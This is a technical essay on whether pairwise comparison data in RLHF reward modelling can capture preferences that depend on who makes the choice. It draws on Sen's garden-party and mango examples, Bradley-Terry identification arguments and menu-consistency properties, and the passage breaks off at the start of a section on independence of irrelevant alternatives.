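# Can pairwise comparisons capture preferences that depend on who chooses?

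## Pairwise comparisons and preferences that depend on the chooser

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their choices and judgments. Developers of language models mostly use a form of it called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control theory.

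Economists have long inferred what people prefer from what they choose, and represented those preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each thing a person might receive. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often take this approach for granted, including the assumption that a utility or reward function can represent what people prefer. The approach works well enough when a person cares only about what she gets. But people also care how they get it. Someone may be glad to receive a thing but unwilling to take it, or may want to make a decision personally even when another person would decide the same way. These preferences depend on the chooser, meaning whoever makes the choice that brings the outcome about, and it is far from obvious that answers to "which of these two is better?" can express them.

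### What a comparison records

A pairwise comparison has three parts: a context, the option someone preferred and the option that person rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write it as a triplet $(x, y^+, y^-)$. For a language model, $x$ is the prompt (the user's request, with any conversation before it) and the two $y$'s are candidate responses. The person who chooses between them is called an annotator. Suppose the prompt asks for a note declining a wedding invitation, and the annotator prefers the warmer of two drafts. The record then contains the request, the warm draft and the curt draft, but not how strongly the annotator felt or why.

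A pairwise comparison also records a judgment, which can be poor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating such labels as ground truth. It notes that annotators follow instructions, work under time pressure and judge from within a particular culture, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that some will reward a confident answer that is wrong.

To get from records to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistical paper of 1952. It gives every response a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

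$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 1 point more than another, the chance that an annotator prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 points makes it 88%, and equal scores make it 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, states the general rule that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

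The formula is restrictive because it ties the odds for one pair of responses to the odds for other pairs. A 1-point gap means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If A beats B at those odds and B beats C at the same odds, then the formula requires A to beat C at about 7.4 to 1, even if real annotators choose differently when they compare A with C. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits a set of preferences exactly when each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of their numbers. Real data may not meet this condition, but training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that these scores give the predicted probabilities closest to the true ones, on average over the pairs that were compared.

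A reward model is the trained function that supplies these scores. Developers usually make one by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each record, they compute a penalty, $\log(1+e^{-(r^+ - r^-)})$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

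*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually use the scores to train the AI, favoring high-scoring responses but penalizing large departures from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores 1 point apart. After training, the higher-scoring one appears 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time if $\beta = 5$. A modest preference among annotators can therefore become a nearly fixed habit of the AI, which is why it matters so much what the annotators preferred.

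Each response gets only one score, however many people compared the responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. They also explain that when the disagreements are real, the method, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking by this score favors broad acceptability over depth of support, because an annotator who cares intensely about how a decision was made counts the same as one who barely minds.

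### The chair and the mango

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) gave the classic account of preferences that depend on who chooses. He argued that preferences can respond to the process of choice, including "the identity of the chooser". In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party sees at once which chair is the most comfortable. She is delighted if the host steers her to it, but if she has to find her own seat, she takes a plainer one. Similarly, a person who likes mangoes better than apples may refuse to take the last mango from the basket, but be very pleased when somebody else insists that she have it.

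The guest's own choice of chair and her expression when the host seats her both reflect real preferences. Someone who saw only her choice would conclude that she prefers plain chairs, while someone who saw only her expression would conclude the opposite.

On Sen's account, the guest is consistent. She may well be picking what she considers best, provided that she ranks more than seating arrangements. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the end result (who sits in which chair), from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it, including who did the choosing. If the guest ends up in the best chair, the culmination outcome is the same whether the host put her there or she made for it herself, but the comprehensive outcome differs. The guest plainly has a process preference, which is a preference about how a choice is made, as distinct from what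 results.

Sen's notation makes the dependence explicit by attaching conditions to the ranking. An ordinary theory gives person $i$ a single ranking $R_i$. Sen allows a ranking $R_i^{\,j,S}$ that can vary with the chooser $j$ and with the menu $S$, the set of options on offer. Write $P$ for strict preference, $g$ for the guest, $h$ for the host, and $c$ and $p$ for the comfortable and the plain chair. The garden party then comes to

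$$c \; P_g^{\,h,S} \; p \qquad \text{but} \qquad p \; P_g^{\,g,S} \; c.$$

The menu $S$ is the same on both sides, and so is the person whose preference it is. Only the chooser has changed. (One can also keep a single ranking and write the chooser into the description of each outcome, a manoeuvre with costs of its own.)

The Bradley-Terry score $r(x,y)$, by contrast, takes only a context and a response, with no index for $j$ or $S$. The prompt or the response could mention the chooser, but the format doesn't require it. An annotator who reads two answers without being told who will act on them has to imagine a chooser or ignore who is choosing.

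### Why the guest leaves the chair

Sen offers four explanations for the guest's behaviour at the party. The guest would act the same way under all four, but they would mislead a learner in quite different ways.

The guest may leave a comfortable chair to others because a reputation for being considerate will help her later. If so, we would expect her to take it when nobody is looking. An annotator who compares seating plans alone at a screen has no reputation at stake, so their data would probably show a simple preference for comfortable chairs. A model fitted to those data would then predict the guest's public behaviour badly.

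She may also be acting on a moral commitment. She may think it wrong to take the best seat and leave the others with worse ones, even if she never puts this into words. If so, she should still leave the best chair when nobody else is in the garden. Her choices would then mislead anyone who inferred her welfare from them, because she passes over the chair that would be better for her. A reward model trained on those choices would score the plain chair higher, and an assistant that used the scores to pick a chair for her benefit would bring her the worse one.

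Sen's next explanation is that the difference lies in the chooser's own well-being. She dislikes the looks people give her when she dashes for the good chair, and this discomfort outweighs the chair's comfort. The process of choosing affects her well-being just as the chair does, so she should be willing to trade one against the other. If the plain chairs were bad enough, she would take the comfortable one despite the looks. A learner would need to know the size of the discomfort as well as its direction.

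Or she may simply be following convention. People at garden parties do not rush for the best seat, and she does as they do, without calculation or any particular ethical motive. Conventions vary by setting, and the same woman may race for a seat on a commuter train. A learner that recorded her as someone who gives up good seats would mispredict what she does on the train.

An observer could not tell these explanations apart by watching the party alone. They would have to change the circumstances by removing the onlookers, making the plain chairs worse or moving to a place with different manners. The distinction is easy to neglect because a model that ignores it can still predict her behaviour at garden parties well and go wrong only when the setting changes.

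### Menus, frames and other people's shares

Chooser dependence means that how much a person values an outcome varies with who chose it. Menu dependence means that how she ranks two options varies with what else is available. The mango example contains both, and adding a second mango to the basket helps separate them. The entries show which fruit she would rather end up with.

| | One mango in the basket | Two mangoes in the basket |
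|---|---|---|
| She picks for herself | Apple | Mango |
| Someone else picks for her | Mango | Mango |

In the column with one mango, her ranking changes with the chooser. In the row where she picks for herself, it changes with the menu, because taking a mango is decent if another is left. An investigator who used only baskets with more than one mango would find no chooser dependence. This complicates comparison data, because when someone is offered one mango and one apple, the mango is the last one. A comparison between two options is also a menu, and Sen has theorems on when choices from different menus are consistent with each other.

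Both kinds of dependence differ from framing effects, in which the wording of a decision changes but the decision does not. For example, patients accept an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Most people who see the two descriptions side by side agree that their answers should match. The guest, however, can compare her two situations and still want the chair if the host gives it to her but not if she takes it herself, because who acts is a real difference between them. There is a good case for a learner to average out shifts caused by wording, but averaging out shifts caused by who chooses would discard part of what the person wants.

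The guest may be generous, but generosity cannot explain why she leaves the good chair to others and yet is delighted when the host gives it to her. An economist can model her concern for the other guests' comfort by letting her utility depend on everyone's seat. But the others are exactly as badly off when the host gives her the chair as when she takes it, so that concern would leave her sorry, or at least uneasy, in both cases. Any preference over who ends up where, however selfless, ranks culmination outcomes, and the culmination outcome is the same in both cases.

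### Reversals and the value of choosing

The guest's ranking of the chairs reverses when the chooser changes. Reversal is the most striking form of chooser dependence, but a person's valuations can depend on the chooser even when their ranking stays the same. For example, many people like to pick their own holiday, even though they would go to the same beach if someone else picked.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, give a formula that holds both cases. They split the value of an option into a part that ignores the chooser and a remainder:

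$$V(x,p,c) = \tilde V(x,p) + \Delta(x,p,c).$$

Here $x$ is the option (above, it was the context), $p$ is a price for keeping the choice, and $c$ is 1 if the person chooses and 0 if a delegate does. A delegate is anyone or anything that chooses on her behalf. They set $\Delta$ to zero under delegation, so $\Delta$ measures what choosing personally adds or takes away compared with having the delegate choose.

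Suppose, with made-up numbers and a price of zero, that when the host does the seating, the comfortable chair is worth 10 to the guest and the plain one 8. If choosing for herself adds 3 to whichever chair she picks, the values become 13 and 11, and the order stays the same. If it instead takes 4 off the comfortable chair and nothing off the plain one, the values become 6 and 8, and the order reverses. When $\Delta$ is the same for every option, it is the intrinsic value of choosing, which is what a person would give up to make a choice personally when doing so brings no better result. When $\Delta$ varies between options, it can reverse the order if it varies enough to outweigh the gap in $\tilde V$.

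The clause "when doing so brings no better result" rules out the more mundane reason people usually have to keep a decision in their own hands, which is that they can get a better result. If a careless host would seat the guest at random, she can expect a value of 9, but she can get 10 by picking the better chair herself, leaving aside how that looks. The extra 1 is an instrumental benefit and is not evidence of a taste for choosing. Freundt and colleagues removed this benefit by giving each participant two lotteries that the person valued equally, as best the researchers could establish, and asking what the person would pay to pick between them. The intrinsic value of choosing can be negative, and it was for 27% of their 1,422 participants, who would have given something up to have another person pick. It also depends on who the other chooser is, and the average fell by half when the alternative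 was a coin toss instead of a human delegate. Freundt and colleagues treated $\Delta$ as a constant in their estimates, so their result is about the value of choosing and does not show how common reversals are.

A reversal changes which option a person ranks higher, whereas a constant intrinsic value of choosing leaves the ranking unchanged because it adds the same amount to every option. That value affects only what she would pay to keep the choice or give it up.

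### Annotator, user and AI

Two people might choose the chair at the garden party, but the case of an AI assistant involves three parties. Discussions of "human preferences" tend not to distinguish them.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a place at a conference dinner. Long before this request, an annotator compared two sample replies to a similar one. One reply reported a seat next to the guest of honour and the other a seat near the kitchen, and the annotator preferred the reply with the better seat. The annotator was choosing between two pieces of text. The choice assigned no seat, nobody at the dinner would know about it, and the annotator would not be eating there. The user is the person served, who sits in the seat and lives with how she got it. The assistant is the chooser of the seat in Sen's sense, because it is the one that acts.

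Developers know that the annotator and the user are different people. Halpern and colleagues list three directions in which a learned preference model has to generalise: from the responses annotators saw to new ones, from the prompts in the data to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. They do not list generalising from one chooser to another. Even if the annotators matched the users in taste, culture and everything else, the comparisons would still record what people think of a seat when they are reading about it. People may think differently of the seat when they, or something acting in their name, have just reserved it ahead of everyone else.

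It is not clear in advance whether the assistant is like Sen's host, from whom the user can accept the good seat with pleasure, or whether using it is more like taking the chair herself. That probably depends on why she would have held back. If she minds the looks from other diners, an assistant that books the seat a week early may spare her most of them. If she thinks it wrong to take the best place, having software take it for her changes little. If she is guarding her reputation, the answer depends on whether the other diners blame her for what her assistant did. And if she goes by convention, there may not yet be a settled one about what an assistant may reserve for its user.

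## What comparison data can and cannot identify about the chooser

Users differ in whether they would mind their assistant reserving the good seat. Whether a developer can learn a particular user's preference from comparisons depends on which kinds of comparisons the developer collects, and collecting more of the same kind may not help. A quantity is "identified" if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. If two different sets of values predict exactly the same answers to the comparisons, no number of answers will distinguish them.

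The formula that Freundt and colleagues use for the value of an option makes the question exact. Without the price, it reads

$$V(x,c)=\tilde V(x)+\Delta(x,c),$$

where, as before, $c$ is 1 if the person chooses the outcome $x$ herself and 0 if someone else does, and $\Delta$, which is zero if someone else chooses, is what choosing personally adds or takes away. The application of this formula to comparison data is an original derivation, and so is every calculation with fruit; the theorems belong to the works named beside them.

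In the earlier example of the woman and the basket with one mango, suppose she is the only annotator, so differences in taste between people don't affect the data. Suppose also that when someone else picks for her, the mango is worth 1 and the apple 0, but when she takes the last mango herself, embarrassment reduces its value to her by 2 points.

| | Mango | Apple | Mango minus apple |
|---|---|---|---|
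| Someone else chooses | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| She chooses | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose also that, for any given chooser, her answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This assumption favors the model, but it ensures that any errors below come from the effect of who chooses. The mango then wins 73% of the comparisons in which someone else chooses and 27% of those in which she does.

### The chooser is always the same

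If every comparison concerns fruit that someone else hands her, the mango wins 73% of the time and the learned difference settles at +1. If every comparison concerns fruit she takes herself, the difference settles at −1. Each value is correct for its chooser. In both cases the model fits perfectly, and testing it on held-out comparisons would reveal no problem, because they have the same chooser as the rest.

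If someone else always chooses, such data put no limit on the chooser's effect. $\Delta(\text{mango},1)$ could be −2, 0 or 50 without changing any prediction. The error appears only when someone reuses the scores. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on the +1 difference with $\beta=5$, the setting that earlier turned a 1-point gap into a near certainty, and the woman then regards what the assistant takes as taken by her. The assistant will take the last mango more than 99% of the time.

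A developer will get a dataset of this kind, even without planning to, if the instructions never mention who will act and the annotators all picture the same default chooser.

### The chooser varies and nobody records it

Annotators may also picture different choosers, or one annotator may picture different choosers on different days. Suppose the woman imagines herself choosing in half of the comparisons and someone else in the other half. The mango wins $0.5\times 73\%+0.5\times 27\%=50\%$ of the time, so the learned difference is zero and she looks indifferent, although she has a clear preference in every comparison.

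If someone else is choosing in 80% of the comparisons, the mango wins about 64% of all comparisons and the learned difference is about 0.57. This matches neither the difference of $1$ when someone else is choosing nor the difference of $-1$ otherwise, and it is slightly less than their weighted average, $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 1=0.6$.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and even the day of the week. They don't discuss the chooser, but an unrecorded chooser fits the definition. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda scores, whatever the hidden context is. The model therefore combines the views one annotator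 holds in different circumstances by the same rule it uses to combine the views of different annotators.

The proof is short. At the best fit, moving any one score up or down no longer reduces the penalty. This happens only when the model's predicted win rate for each option, averaged over its opponents $z$, equals the actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an option has a higher learned score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

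Adding a third fruit to the data can break a tie between the first two. Suppose a banana is worth −1 to the woman no matter who chooses, and the choosers are again evenly mixed. The mango and the apple still tie when she compares them directly. The apple beats the banana 73% of the time. The mango beats it 88% of the time when someone else chooses and 50% of the time when she does, which averages to 69%. The apple therefore scores about 0.06 points higher than the mango, although the two would score equally without the banana in the data.

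The comparisons with the banana also violate the Bradley-Terry model, even though the model holds exactly for each chooser. Under the model, if the mango ties with the apple, their scores must be equal, so the mango should beat the banana as often as the apple does. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test, which is that a single set of scores can fit the data only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the log odds around the loop from mango to apple to banana and back sum to $0+1-0.80=0.20$, so no single set of scores fits.

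Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model fits if the winning and losing responses are statistically independent of each other within each context. A hidden chooser can destroy this independence. If the mango lost, the woman is more likely to have been the chooser, which changes the odds on what beat it. Pukdee and colleagues note that independence more commonly fails when the better response is produced by editing the worse one.

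They also simulated what happens when a developer fits the model anyway. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came at least as close to their target as they did in data that obeyed the model. But the predicted probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points in data that obeyed the model. A developer who only watched the scores stabilize would miss this error. To find it, they would have to check the predicted probabilities against actual frequencies.

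If the score differences around a loop of comparisons don't sum to zero, the developer learns only that something is wrong. A hidden chooser could be the cause, but so could annotators who pay more attention to some pairs than to others, according to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Passing the test doesn't rule out a hidden chooser either. With only a mango and an apple to compare, there is no loop to check, and some score difference fits any win rate between 0% and 100%.

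### Averages and repeated answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned score gives the same ranking as the average value over the choosers in the data if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every option. This condition is reasonable for passing moods, but it fails for the last mango, because the chooser's identity changes the value of the mango but not of the apple.

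The failure can change which option ranks higher. If the 80/20 mix stays the same but taking the mango is so embarrassing that the difference is −6 when the woman chooses, the mango still wins 59% of comparisons. The learned difference is then +0.34, but the average difference is $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 6=-0.4$. A woman who preferred the mango by 0.34 points regardless of who chose would give answers in the same proportions, so no analysis of those answers could distinguish the two cases.

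Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns from comparisons with hidden context can correctly rank options by average preference in every case, however many comparisons it receives. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but their comparisons count no more than anyone else's.

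For the chooser, though, the average is probably not the right target. Averaging over students makes sense when one chatbot must serve them all. But when an assistant picks a fruit for the woman, a particular chooser is making the choice, and what she wants to happen depends on who that chooser is. An average over the choosers that happened to appear in the training data would be the wrong number even if a developer could compute it.

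Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50% result in anonymous forced-choice data is compatible with three different situations: everyone is wavering, people are firmly split into two camps, or nobody has a preference and the form forces them to state one. Asking the same person twice separates a firm split from wavering, because people in firm camps give the same answer both times. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. It would also let annotators avoid picking a side when their honest answer is "it depends who is choosing".

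In the even mix of choosers, now with many annotators who share the woman's tastes, two different annotators disagree half the time. If each annotator pictures the same chooser both times she is asked, her own two answers disagree only 39% of the time ($2\times 0.73\times 0.27$), and the gap between 50% and 39% shows that annotators differ in some lasting way. If she pictures a new chooser each time, her own answers also disagree half the time, and the data look like pure wavering. Repeated questions therefore reveal a lasting difference only if each annotator keeps the same chooser in mind. Even then, the difference could just as well be in how much annotators like mangoes.

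*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) addresses a related problem: average utility across a population cannot be recovered when each user makes only one comparison. Repeated comparisons by one user in one context give information about that user's win probabilities, and so about the size of the utility differences. The same would hold for choosers if the developer knew which comparisons had the same chooser.

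Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another partial remedy by estimating a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text could account for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method can therefore detect that an unrecorded factor matters, but someone still has to work out what the factor is.

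### The records name the chooser, and both options share it

The obvious fix is to write the chooser into the context. Each record then states that someone else is choosing, or that the woman is, and she compares the two fruits on that basis. The model learns a score $r(x,c)$ for each fruit and each chooser, and with enough data it finds a difference of +1 in one case and −1 in the other. The reversal is now plain. Subtracting one difference from the other gives

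$$\Delta(\text{mango},1)-\Delta(\text{apple},1)=-1-1=-2,$$

which is the embarrassment of taking the last mango. This is a large gain for a small change in the format.

The developer also needs the label when using the scores. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the possible error of a context-dependent reward model into errors in predicting preferences for the true context and errors from assuming the wrong context. In the mango example, a model with both differences exactly right is still wrong by 2 points if it scores the fruit for the wrong chooser.

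But something is still missing. Suppose the woman enjoys choosing for its own sake, which adds 3 to the value of every outcome she chooses.

| | Mango | Apple | Mango minus apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| She chooses | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| She chooses, with 3 added | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The extra 3 points don't change the last column. When she chooses, the mango still beats the apple 27% of the time, and the comparisons in which someone else chooses are unaffected. The same is true for any number of fruits and any added amount. If $k(c)$ depends only on the chooser, the scores $r(x,c)$ and $r(x,c)+k(c)$ give identical predictions for every pair of options with the same chooser.

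But the 3 points matter a great deal to her. Without them, her best choice is the apple, worth 0, and she would be better off if a host insisted that she have the mango, worth 1. With them, choosing the apple is worth 3, and she would give up as much as 2 points to choose for herself, even if the host were sure to give her the mango. An assistant that makes decisions for her helps her in the first case and harms her in the second. Data of this kind can therefore show reversals but not the intrinsic value of choosing.

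In economics, *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) considers a person whose utility depends on both the option she picks and the set she picks it from. Adding to her utility any amount that depends only on the set leaves all her choices from that set unchanged, so those choices cannot show whether a policy that changes the set helps or hurts her. The argument about the 3 points is the same, with the chooser in place of the set. An earlier theorem, which Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) call trivial once stated in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, goes further. Whatever a person chooses in each situation, her behaviour is consistent with any one of those situations being the one that makes her happiest.

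Machine learning has versions of the same gap. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method works because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels when it compares two responses to that prompt. If the prompt names the chooser, the value of having that chooser cancels too. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives another example, in which annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code. The resulting data provide no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of code.

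A trained reward model returns a score for each fruit and each chooser, but the difference between scores for different choosers would depend on how the network happened to generalise, or on a convention. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses such a convention for a similar problem, in which each user compares items and the model sets every user's average score to zero. That is harmless there because the aim is to rank items. Applied to choosers, the same convention would give the mango and the apple scores of 0.5 and −0.5 when someone else chooses and −0.5 and 0.5 when the woman does. Choosing would then appear to have no value of its own, because the analyst had set the average for each chooser to zero.

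A larger dataset would not help either. Pukdee and colleagues derive a bound on the error of learned scores, which grows as the comparisons become less connected, meaning less able to link the scores of different responses. If we treat each combination of fruit and chooser as a separate item, the comparisons join the mango to the apple within each row but never join one row to the other, so connectivity between the rows is zero and the bound is infinite.

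Weak connections between the training comparisons and the test questions seem to reduce accuracy even in ordinary datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions. Two datasets that emphasise safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third, SHP, was much better connected to the test questions and reached 78%, even though its typical score differences were smaller. Four datasets are suggestive evidence at best, but the number of comparisons cannot explain the difference because it was the same for all of them.

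### The two options differ in chooser

A comparison across choosers, such as "someone gives you the mango" against "you take the apple", connects the rows. For the woman who gets nothing from choosing, the gift is worth 1 and taking the apple is worth 0, so she prefers the gift 73% of the time. For the woman who gets 3 extra points from choosing, the gift is still worth 1 but taking the apple is worth 3, so she prefers taking the apple 88% of the time. This kind of comparison can therefore distinguish two people who would look the same in every comparison that keeps the chooser fixed.

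How well a comparison isolates the value of choosing depends on the fruit. The clearest test compares an apple she is given with an apple she picks herself. The woman who gets no extra points from choosing is indifferent, while the woman who gets 3 prefers to pick the apple herself 95% of the time. If both options are a mango, picking it herself also brings the embarrassment of taking the last one, which subtracts 2 points. That leaves a 1-point advantage, so she prefers to pick the mango herself only 73% of the time. An investigator who used only mangoes would greatly underestimate how much she cares about choosing.

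Three differences determine all four values, up to an added constant that doesn't affect any comparison. Comparisons within each chooser give two of these differences, and a comparison across choosers gives the third. The other comparisons across choosers can then be used to check the scoring scheme. If their results contradict the predictions, the scheme is wrong somewhere, perhaps because the woman's answers don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

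In the usual format, both responses answer the same prompt, so if the prompt states who is choosing, annotators never compare responses across choosers. A developer could allow such comparisons by putting the chooser into the responses instead, or by letting annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing across prompts for an unrelated reason, which is that the two items tend to differ more, making annotations more reliable. When preferences depend on the chooser, cross-prompt comparisons would also link the scores for different choosers.

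Freundt and colleagues asked people what they would pay to pick a lottery themselves, in effect collecting comparisons across choosers with money at stake. They caution that only the difference between choosing and delegating affects behaviour, so someone willing to pay might enjoy choosing or might dislike having another person choose for her. An assistant that she no longer saw as "another person" might avoid causing that dislike, but it could not restore the enjoyment of choosing.

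A deeper difficulty is that real choices can mislead an observer about whether the chooser wanted to have the choice. Bernheim and colleagues give an example, taken from earlier work by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love someone else to take over and give her everything, but whenever she could have shared, she feels responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. If she is offered the chance to hand the decision to someone who is certain to give her all the money, she refuses, because handing it over would be a way of taking everything. She splits the money equally instead. An observer would conclude that she values making the decision, but she wishes it had never been hers.

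Asking Norma to choose who will pick the chooser doesn't help, since she can feel responsible at every stage. Bernheim and colleagues prove that choices about choices, to any fixed depth, cannot identify the value of simply being assigned an outcome unless we assume that these feelings stop at some level. The choices themselves cannot test that assumption. Kőszegi and Rabin accept a similar conclusion but are not very troubled by it. They note that choices alone cannot even prove that a person is better off when she can avoid a painful early death, and that we rely on common sense to conclude this. They consider the extra assumptions often innocuous, but not in some cases, including preferences about sharing with others.

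The woman with the mango may be in Norma's position. If she knows that the host will insist that she have the mango, asking the host to choose is rather like taking it herself. An annotator comparing two descriptions can say that she would rather be given the mango without arranging to get it. She therefore avoids Norma's problem, provided she doesn't feel guilty merely for saying so, but she has nothing at stake and must predict how each situation would feel. Bernheim and colleagues accept a similar trade-off in their solution, which supplements people's choices with their reports of guilt, pride and other feelings.

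## When choices between pairs predict choices from larger menus

A pairwise comparison offers two options, but most real decisions offer more, and a language model picks each reply from a vast number of possible replies. Anyone who trains a model on pairs therefore assumes that choices between two options predict choices from larger menus. This assumption can fail even if the chooser never changes, and economists worked out exactly what it requires decades ago.

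### Contraction and expansion

The set $C(S)$ consists of the options a person would be willing to choose from the menu $S$. It contains several options if she would be equally happy with any of them. Sen used two properties to relate choices from different menus.

Contraction consistency, or Property $\alpha$, requires that an option she would choose from a menu remains one she would choose after other options disappear:

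$$x\in C(S)\ \text{and}\ x\in T\subseteq S\ \Rightarrow\ x\in C(T).$$

If a person picks the mango from a basket that also holds an apple and a banana, they should still pick it when the banana is gone.

Expansion consistency, or Property $\gamma$, goes the other way. If she would choose an option from each of two menus, she should also choose it from the two combined:

$$x\in C(S)\ \text{and}\ x\in C(T)\ \Rightarrow\ x\in C(S\cup T).$$

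If she picks the mango over the apple and also over the banana, she should pick it when all three are there.

Sen proved in 1971 that a person's choices satisfy both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ exactly when a single preference relation explains them all, meaning that from any menu the person chooses the options that nothing else on the menu beats (as stated in Brandt and Dong, 2022, *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*). For such a person, the $S$ in $R_i^{\,j,S}$, the notation Sen used for the garden party, is unnecessary.

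From here it is a short step to pairs. A ranking that explains every choice also explains choices from menus of two, where she is willing to choose $x$ over $y$ exactly when $x$ ranks at least as high. Pairs therefore reveal the whole ranking, and the ranking gives a formula for every larger menu:

$$C(S)=\{x\in S:\ x\in C(\{x,y\})\ \text{for every other}\ y\in S\}.$$

In words, she chooses every option that she doesn't reject in any pairwise comparison with another option on the menu. Both properties are also necessary for the formula to hold. An option that is never rejected in pairwise comparisons within a menu is never rejected within a smaller menu that contains it, so $\alpha$ holds. If an option is never rejected in pairwise comparisons within either of two menus, it is never rejected within their union, so $\gamma$ holds.

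"Only if" applies to this formula, not to every use of pairs. Brandt and Dong discuss voting rules that violate $\alpha$ even though they depend only on pairwise majorities. One is the top cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then all three win from the full menu under this rule, even though each loses to one of the others. An observer who knew that a person chose this way could still predict her choices from pairs, but the pairs alone would not reveal the rule.

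### One mango, then two

The woman who would rather not take the last mango breaks both properties. As before, a mango is worth 1 to her and an apple 0, but the embarrassment of taking the last mango subtracts 2. For now, we ignore the randomness in her answers.

When the basket holds one mango and two apples, she takes an apple. Her choices from pairs predict this, because she takes the apple whenever the basket holds one mango and one apple.

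If a second mango is added, she takes a mango, because she can leave one behind. Her choices between pairs still predict that she will take an apple. A pair of unlike fruits contains only one of each, so a rule against taking the last of a kind applies in every such pair, and she always takes the apple over the mango. The only pair with two mangoes has no apple in it. However many pairs the learner observes, none will show her taking a mango when an apple is available.

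(Strictly, the apple in such a pair is also the last of its kind. If taking the last apple embarrassed her just as much, the two costs would cancel and she would take the mango. The example needs her to mind more about mangoes, perhaps because they are what everyone else wants.)

Property $\alpha$ fails because she would choose a mango from the full basket but not from a basket with just that mango and the apple. Property $\gamma$ fails because she would choose the apple from a basket with one mango and from a basket with the other, but not from the two combined. Brandt and Dong examine a looser standard, in which rankings may vary with the menu as long as a strict preference survives the removal of other options. They credit Tyson with proving in 2008 that choices meet this standard exactly when they satisfy $\gamma$. Her choices don't meet it, because her strict preference for a mango over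 the apple reverses when the other mango is removed.

An annotator who compares "a mango" with "an apple" on a screen deprives no one of fruit, and will choose the mango if they share the woman's tastes and do not imagine taking fruit from a basket. A learner trained on that answer correctly predicts her choice from the full basket, but wrongly predicts that she will take the mango when only one is left. The two kinds of pairwise data therefore fail on different baskets, and neither is simply the more accurate record of what she likes.

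### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Real answers are noisy, so the assumption needs a version for probabilities. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as

$$P(x\mid S)\,/\,P(y\mid S)\;=\;P(x\mid T)\,/\,P(y\mid T)$$

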